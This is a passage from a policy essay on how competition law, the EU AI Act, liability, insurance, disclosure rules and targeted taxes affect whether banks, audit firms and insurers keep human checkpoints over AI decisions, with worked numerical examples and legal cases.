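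A standard for human checkpoints would need similar safeguards. If large audit firms wrote it alone and it excluded a cheaper AI product, the supplier could argue that it had been shut out just as the plastic manufacturer was. The firms would face less legal risk if investors and AI suppliers had real votes, and if the standard were based on published tests of how many errors each method missed.

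### The current federal position

Firms have less official advice than they did a few years ago. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. This did not change the law, but it removed the agencies' general account of how they would apply it. The agencies had issued no replacement by February 2026 (Amato, *FTC and DOJ request public comments*), when they asked for views on new guidelines (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

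Officials have recently commented on AI developers that want to slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration has since dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

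Congress has shown some interest in an exemption. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. An exemption written for AI companies might not help a bank or an audit firm that only uses their products.

### Europe and benefits to outsiders

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Unlike the Sherman Act, it contains a general exemption for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must restrict competition no more than necessary, and it must leave substantial competition in the market. Firms have to judge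 for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and an authority or court may later disagree.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally falls outside the ban if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms.

The guidelines are more lenient toward sustainability standards, because participants may bind themselves to comply. Other firms must remain free to stay out, and participants must remain free to exceed the standard. The standard must also meet at least one of two tests: it causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of the market. The agreement among ten audit firms survives only if at least eight of them, with 80% of the market, stay in, so it would have to pass the first test.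 An extra £4,000 would raise the price of a £100,000 audit by 4%, but the guidelines do not set a percentage that counts as significant.

Human checkpoints may not count as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly and mention human rights, but not human oversight of AI. A check that protects loan applicants from discrimination would probably fit the definition more easily than one that looks for accounting fraud.

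A safety benefit to outsiders counts only in part. The guidelines include collective benefits such as cleaner air, but the customers who pay for the agreement must substantially overlap with the people who benefit, and must gain enough to make up for what they lose. In the audit example, clients pay £40 million more and outsiders avoid £60 million of harm. If £15 million of that benefit goes to the clients, they are £25 million worse off, and the agreement fails the test even though it is good for society. Banks might have a stronger case, because most people whom a scam could harm also have a bank account.

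EU law gives professional bodies another possible defence. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. An accountancy body might defend a rule on human review in the same way. However, the court held in 2023 that this defence does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

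British law has the same basic ban and exemption, but the Competition and Markets Authority is more generous to agreements that fight climate change. Under its 2023 guidance, it counts their benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. Far more of the £60 million would count that way. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so the ordinary test applies to an agreement on human checkpoints.

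### Agreements with employees

A union contract can achieve some things that competitors may not agree among themselves. Workers who jointly demand higher pay are agreeing not to compete with each other on pay, so competition law would threaten every union without an exception. American law protects unions and the contracts they sign, including those with groups of employers that bargain together. In *Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court protected a contract that stopped Chicago food shops from selling meat in the evening, because the shops' hours affected the butchers' hours and workload. A limit on how many alerts an investigator must review each day concerns workload even more directly. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *Albany* (1999) that collective agreements to improve working conditions fall outside Article 101.

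This protection does not cover every agreement between a union and an employer. In *Pennington*, also from 1965, the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on other employers. Large banks therefore could not get a union to promise to impose an expensive staffing ratio on their smaller rivals. Banks also could not use joint bargaining to fix their fees. A clause about which AI products a bank may sell to its customers would be harder to defend than one about caseloads, because it is further from working conditions.

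### Three drafts

Suppose several large banks want to keep people reviewing money-laundering alerts and ask their lawyers about three drafts.

| Draft | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary published standard | Courts weigh its effects; low risk if the process is open | Normally outside the ban |
| Binding minimum ratio of checkers | Courts might prohibit it outright, and would not accept safety as a defence | Probably a restriction; exemption uncertain |
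| Joint refusal to buy AI without a human approval step | High risk of outright prohibition if the banks have market power | Probably banned as a boycott |

The voluntary standard is the safest because each bank remains free to ignore it and compete on cost. It could describe a human approval step and a test with planted errors, which any bank could adopt. The banks should let an independent tester handle the results so that they do not learn one another's costs or staffing plans. The drawback is that a bank can drop the standard whenever it likes. A large investor or business customer could make the standard more effective by deciding, on its own, to deal only with banks that pass the test. The engineers' ruling did not restrict individual decisions of this kind.

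A binding ratio removes a way for banks to compete. If the ratio required a bank to employ 100 investigators but a new AI system let 25 catch as many launderers, the bank would have to employ 75 people it did not need. At $100,000 each, those employees would cost $7.5 million a year. European authorities would also ask why the banks had not chosen a less restrictive rule, such as a minimum detection rate. The banks would do better to ask a regulator to impose the ratio, because firms are allowed to lobby together for a rule even when the law bars them from agreeing on it privately. Banks whose investigators have a union could also negotiate a caseload limit with the union.

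The joint refusal to buy is the most legally dangerous draft, because it directly harms a third party with a strong reason to sue. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the manufacturer of a gas heater complained that gas companies would not supply gas for it because an industry association had refused its seal of approval. The association said its tests covered safety, but the manufacturer called them arbitrary and said its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott, if proved, was illegal outright. Courts have since become more willing to weigh the effects of a boycott, mainly when the firms involved lack market power, but a group of the largest banks might well have it. Each bank may still refuse such products on its own, as long as the banks do not promise one another to do the same.

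### How serious a barrier the law is

Some AI executives see competition law as an obstacle to such agreements. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down together, he asked the government for a narrow waiver to let them discuss safety. Three rivals publicly supported his proposal the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs object only to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

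The suit may fail, since public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement. But it shows that friendly regulators would not be enough to protect a group of banks, because customers can sue too. Even a bank that expected to win might decide that a human checkpoint was not worth years of litigation.

Others think the risk is exaggerated. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied to Amodei that companies can begin without waiting for an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One suggested that a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that the engineers' ruling arguably forbids agencies from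 weighing safety against lost competition.

An agreement among firms that adopt AI is easier to defend in one respect than one among developers. A joint slowdown by developers would delay better products, while banks that agreed to keep their human investigators would still offer the same accounts and loans. Safety standards are also routine in many industries, so fear of competition law is a weak reason not to write one. But a standard that firms may ignore does little to stop a bank from cutting back human checks. Features that would make an agreement last, such as penalties and members with most of the market, also make it legally risky.

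Firms that want a stronger agreement can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this route. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but it would not stop a customer or an excluded AI supplier from suing.

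## Laws, liability, insurance and taxes as alternatives to agreement

Firms that cannot agree to keep their human checks may still keep them if each has its own reason to. In the opening game, which the table also uses, dropping a check saves a firm 100 and does 300 of harm, 60 of it to the firm itself. The firm therefore gains 40 a year, whether or not its rival keeps a check. A law, a lawsuit, an insurance policy or a tax can change that gain. If the gain falls below zero in both cases, each firm keeps its check without having to trust the other.

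| What the firm faces | Gain from dropping if the rival keeps its check | Gain from dropping if the rival drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40 | 40 |
| A fine of 500, with a 5% chance of detection each year | 15 | 15 |
| The same fine, with a 20% chance of detection | −60 | −60 |
| Liability for all the harm | −200 | −200 |
| Liability only for the tenth of the harm to others that victims can trace | 16 | 16 |
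| Damages of 70 for falling below common practice | −30 | 40 |
| Insurance that pays 80% of the firm's own loss, at a fixed premium | 88 | 88 |
| A tax of 60 on dropping the check | −20 | −20 |

Damages for falling below common practice protect a firm's human checks only while its rivals keep theirs. Insurance at a fixed premium makes dropping human checks more attractive. The other measures work regardless of what rivals do, as long as the measures are large enough and someone detects the breach or harm.

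### European law on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI, such as systems that score loan applicants. In the European Commission's current text of the Act, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 of the same text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

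These duties cover three of the four requirements of a human checkpoint fairly well, but not the fourth, time. "Support" could include enough time to review a decision, but the Act sets no minimum, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Most high-risk decisions don't have to wait for anyone's approval. A lender could give one well-trained employee the power to override 5,000 credit scores a day and argue that it had complied. A court might disagree, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

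The EU AI Act contains one clear human check. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for the police and border control. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for decisions about loans or jobs but did not.

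The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU formally amended the Act for the first time, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring and hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

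The Act also gives firms a reason to adopt AI before the rules start. A private firm's high-risk system already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can avoid the oversight duties, while a rival that installs one in January 2028 cannot. The first lender may soon lose the exemption if it keeps upgrading its system.

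Much of the checking that banks and factories do falls outside the high-risk rules. The law firm William Fry reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as ordinarily excluding anti-money-laundering systems unless they are tied to credit scoring. Systems that are tied to it could not use the Act's exception for fraud detection, because that exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The 2026 amendments also clarify that AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, so a factory could use AI to look for scratches on a car door without triggering the rules.

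The European Union's separate money-laundering regulation has a rule on human intervention that does not mention closing alerts, but the regulation does strengthen investigators' authority. From July 2027, banks must protect employees from retaliation for assessing and reporting suspicions, and employees will face no legal liability for reports made in good faith. An investigator who refuses to close an alert on a valued customer will therefore have a better chance of keeping her job.

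### Compliance on paper

A firm cannot escape the AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a person to the process. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This avoids a weakness in a New York City law that requires bias audits of some hiring software. The city's law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may have broken the law, but some may have concluded that it didn't apply because their recruiters kept enough discretion.

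It is too early to measure compliance with the European oversight duties, but there are signs that some firms will treat them as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that firms point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has time to do it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance on AI unevenly between developers and deployers. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

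The Act's fines are large enough to deter token oversight if inspectors can find it. Breaches of the high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the software company Openlayer. A bank with a turnover of €1 billion, for example, could be fined up to €30 million. If it gained €2 million a year by giving its overseers too little time, that fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above one in 15 each year. A minimum review time would make detection easier, because inspectors could check the bank's logs against it.

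### Decisions reserved for a person

Some American states require a person to make certain health insurance decisions. A California law passed in 2024 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to decide that treatment is medically unnecessary. Health insurers may use AI to help, but the AI may not refuse, delay or change care on those grounds. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

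These laws do more than the health insurers' voluntary pledge, because an insurer that breaks them risks a penalty whatever its rivals do. Insurers new to the state have to follow them too. Like the pledge, the laws protect patients from wrongful refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals.

A law that requires a doctor to review an insurer's refusals doesn't ensure that the doctor considers each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had used software to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each. Cigna disputed the report. Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals, so a new law that only repeats this requirement may change little. Arizona's law is stricter because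 it requires doctors to use independent judgment, but to find out whether they do, a regulator would still need to inspect time records or plant wrongful refusals among the cases they review.

### Making firms pay for the harm

The main advantage of liability over a law that requires human checks is that firms can change their checks without waiting for a regulator to change the rules. A firm that has to pay for all the harm its errors cause will keep any check worth its cost, but it can still drop a useless one or replace a person with an AI system that catches more errors.

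Liability works best when the victim notices the error and knows who made it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about how to claim a bereavement discount. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded him about C$800. The customer had a record of the conversation and could easily show what he had lost.

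In many claims, the victim has to show that the firm was negligent, meaning that it took too little care. Courts often judge this by common practice, but they don't have to. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the boats lacked working radios that could have warned them. Few tugboats carried such radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to take a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find a bank careless for dropping a useful human check, even if every other bank had dropped it too, or for relying on people after AI had become clearly better.

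Liability is weaker when the harm is spread across many people who each lose little. If a missed accounting fraud costs each of 100,000 investors £200, the total loss is £20 million, but no investor will hire a lawyer to recover £200. Group lawsuits can help where the law allows them. In Britain, however, the House of Lords held in *Caparo* (1990) that auditors generally owe no duty of care to outsiders who rely on a company's accounts when they buy its shares. Auditors are therefore not liable for some of the harm from a bad audit, even when investors can easily trace the harm to the audit.

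Harm that nobody can trace causes a similar problem. A person robbed by a criminal gang is unlikely to discover which bank closed an alert about the gang's account. In the opening game, the errors do 240 of harm to others. If victims can trace only a tenth of it, the firm expects to pay them 24. Adding its own loss of 60 brings the total to 84, which is still less than the 100 it saves. Courts could in theory make the firm pay ten times the harm in the cases they see, but this would not help if victims never traced any.

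A firm may also cause more harm than it can pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose dropping a check creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of a £10 billion disaster. The expected harm is £10 million a year, so a check that prevents it is worth far more than its cost of £2 million a year. But a firm with assets of £500 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only £500,000 a year and it saves money by dropping the check.

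### The case that existing incentives are enough

Many errors hurt a firm's own customers, who can sue or leave. Trout finds that insurers have less room to improve safety when the risk is small or comes from the product itself, because market forces already add to the pressure from liability. A bank that sends customers' salaries to the wrong accounts will get complaints the same day, so it needs no special law to make it check payments.

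*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing their adoption of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This is evidence against the idea that competition forces firms to automate whatever they can. The leaders may not have been worried about harm to strangers, though, since a malfunction can also be expensive for the firm.

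Existing incentives are probably enough to make firms guard against errors that customers discover quickly and can blame on the firm. They give little reason to expect banks to keep looking for money launderers, whose victims may never know that a bank could have stopped the crime. Regulators' fines partly make up for this, but only when regulators discover the failure.

### When insurers can set the terms

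An insurer can give competing firms the same reason to keep a human check without an agreement among them. If a few insurers cover most audit firms and all charge more for firms without tested human review, a firm that drops its review pays more, as does a new firm that needs insurance but has no tested review. Trout lists other ways insurers can encourage care, such as leaving part of each loss with the firm, monitoring its behaviour, and refusing to pay claims that arise from gross negligence.

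But an insurer has a reason to prevent only the losses it might have to pay. In the opening game, dropping the check costs the firm 60. A policy that covers 80% of this leaves the firm to pay 12, so it gains 88 from dropping the check, up from 40 without insurance. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the insurer finds out and raises the premium by the 48 it expects to pay, the firm's gain returns to 40. The insurer has no reason to charge for the other 240 of harm, because nobody can claim it from the firm.

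Insurance can improve on liability when a firm misjudges a risk or could not pay for the damage. Knight Capital had never had an error like the one that ruined it, but an insurer with records from many brokers might have estimated the danger better. Governments can also make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. The premium then reflects even damage that the firm could not pay for, up to the policy's limit.

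Insurers have improved safety in this way before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards. In American medicine, the Closed Claims Project collected malpractice claims against anaesthetists to find out what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. This approach suited anaesthesia because the harm was serious and obvious, and patients or their families could sue.

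Insurers have also failed to make their customers more careful. Trout describes critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. An insurer that demands expensive human review may lose business to one that doesn't, much as a strict garage loses drivers to a lenient one. Unlike the garage, a lenient insurer loses money if claims rise.

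### Insurance for AI errors

Many firms may not know whether their insurance covers mistakes by AI. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have not priced this risk and are starting to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

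When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the firm bears it. This gives the firm more reason to keep its human checks if it notices the exclusion and could afford to pay. If a small firm could not pay, victims may get nothing. An insurer could instead exclude only losses from decisions that no qualified person had reviewed, which would reward firms for keeping human checks. The insurer would then have to investigate after each loss whether the review had been real.

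Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, agree on standards, and test customers' AI systems before setting prices. Insurers would keep testing during the policy and could require a technical investigation before paying a major claim. They think that, with this cooperation, insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars per firm by 2030. They also warn that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single fault could cause losses at thousands of firms at once and overwhelm an insurer. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market's growth.

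Insurers' tests would help preserve human checkpoints if they covered the whole process, not just the AI. An insurer could plant errors in a bank's alerts and charge the bank less if its reviewers caught more of them. But if a second AI caught as many errors, the insurer would have no reason to charge the bank more for dropping its reviewers. A government that wanted a person who could refuse an order or testify later would have to require one separately.

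Insurance might also speed up the adoption of AI without improving the checks on it. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. Adoption reached 84.4% when firms could buy insurance and 75.0% when they could not. On average, 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it.

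The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insured firms would check less. Even if they checked just as carefully, 13% higher adoption would mean 13% more harm to outsiders, assuming that each adopter caused the same amount of harm and that the work had caused none before. The results come from only three pairs of runs with artificial firms, so the exact figures mean little, but it is plausible that firms adopt a risky technology sooner when someone else shares the losses. Earlier adoption is desirable if AI makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, but harmful if it mainly removes checks that protected the public.

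### Publishing how much firms check

Governments could require firms to publish how much human checking they do. Supporters often have in mind the precedent of greenhouse-gas emissions, which British listed companies have had to disclose in their annual reports since 2013. The 8% cut in emissions that Saeri and colleagues cite comes from a study of this rule by Downar and colleagues (2021).

Emissions are easier to interpret than rates of human checking. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and the companies in the study already measured their emissions for the EU's carbon market. A bank that closes 40% of its alerts without human review may have excellent AI or careless managers. Investors might welcome a high figure as a sign of efficiency, and other banks might then try to match it.

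Publication could also either strengthen or weaken rivals' checks. Firms that deal with one another repeatedly can keep up their checks only if they notice when a rival drops one, and published figures would help them notice. But a bank that had wrongly assumed its rivals still read every alert would learn that it was paying for a check they had abandoned, and might drop it too. Unlike a fine or a tax, publication changes a bank's incentives only through other people's reactions.

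A published detection rate would be more useful than a checking rate. If an outside tester planted the same kinds of errors at every bank, customers and investors could compare how many each bank caught, whether people or machines caught them. Banks should not publish the thresholds below which they close alerts, since money launderers could use them to avoid detection.

The AI Act does not require such reports. Saeri and colleagues point out that its disclosure rules consist of notices to individuals and technical documents for regulators. But European banks will have much of the information. From July 2027 they must keep a record of every assessment of possible money laundering, even if it does not lead to a report. A supervisor could use these records to calculate how many assessments involved a person and how long each took, if the banks' systems record those details.

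### Taxing dropped checks

A general automation tax, like the one Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive from lost consumer spending, would be hard to collect. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a government would first have to decide what counts as AI and who should pay: the developer, the deployer or the owner of the data centre. A company might avoid the tax by moving its computing abroad, or pass the cost on to customers. South Korea avoided some of these difficulties with a measure often called the first robot tax. The government reduced an existing tax credit for investment in automation, so it did not need to define and measure a new activity.

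A tax on removing human checks could be much narrower. For example, a government could charge banks for every money-laundering alert they close without a qualified person's approval. The law would not need to define AI, because the tax would apply whether a language model or a simple rule closed the alert. The licensed bank would owe the tax even if it ran the software in another country. It could still automate its marketing or payroll without being taxed.

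But a bank could easily avoid this tax by having an investigator approve each alert without really reviewing it. If the investigator earns $50 an hour, a five-second approval costs about seven cents, far less than a tax of $2 per alert. The bank would choose the approvals, so the tax would raise little money and wouldn't help catch launderers.

A tax on missed errors, as estimated by an outside tester, would be better. Suppose a bank's alerts include 100 real launderers a year, and each one the bank misses does $50,000 of harm to outsiders on average. If AI alone catches 40% of planted cases, the bank pays a tax of $3 million for the estimated 60 launderers it misses. If adding human reviewers raises the rate to 60%, the tax falls to $2 million. The bank will keep the reviewers as long as they add less than $1 million to its costs, whatever its rivals do. If better AI catches 60% on its own,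 the bank can drop the reviewers without paying more tax.

The weak point is that nobody knows precisely how much harm a missed launderer does, and banks would argue for a low figure. The government would also have to estimate how many launderers the alerts contain. It could use some of the revenue to pay for the testing, which fits Faivre and Cen's argument that AI taxes could fund oversight. They add that the US Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while many other bills might need 60 votes in the Senate.

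A tax is less suitable for checks that protect people's rights. Faivre and Cen suggest that harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy may be poor candidates for taxation. If a bank paid a tax each time it refused an applicant because of her sex, she would still have no loan. A right to have a qualified person reconsider the decision would help her more.
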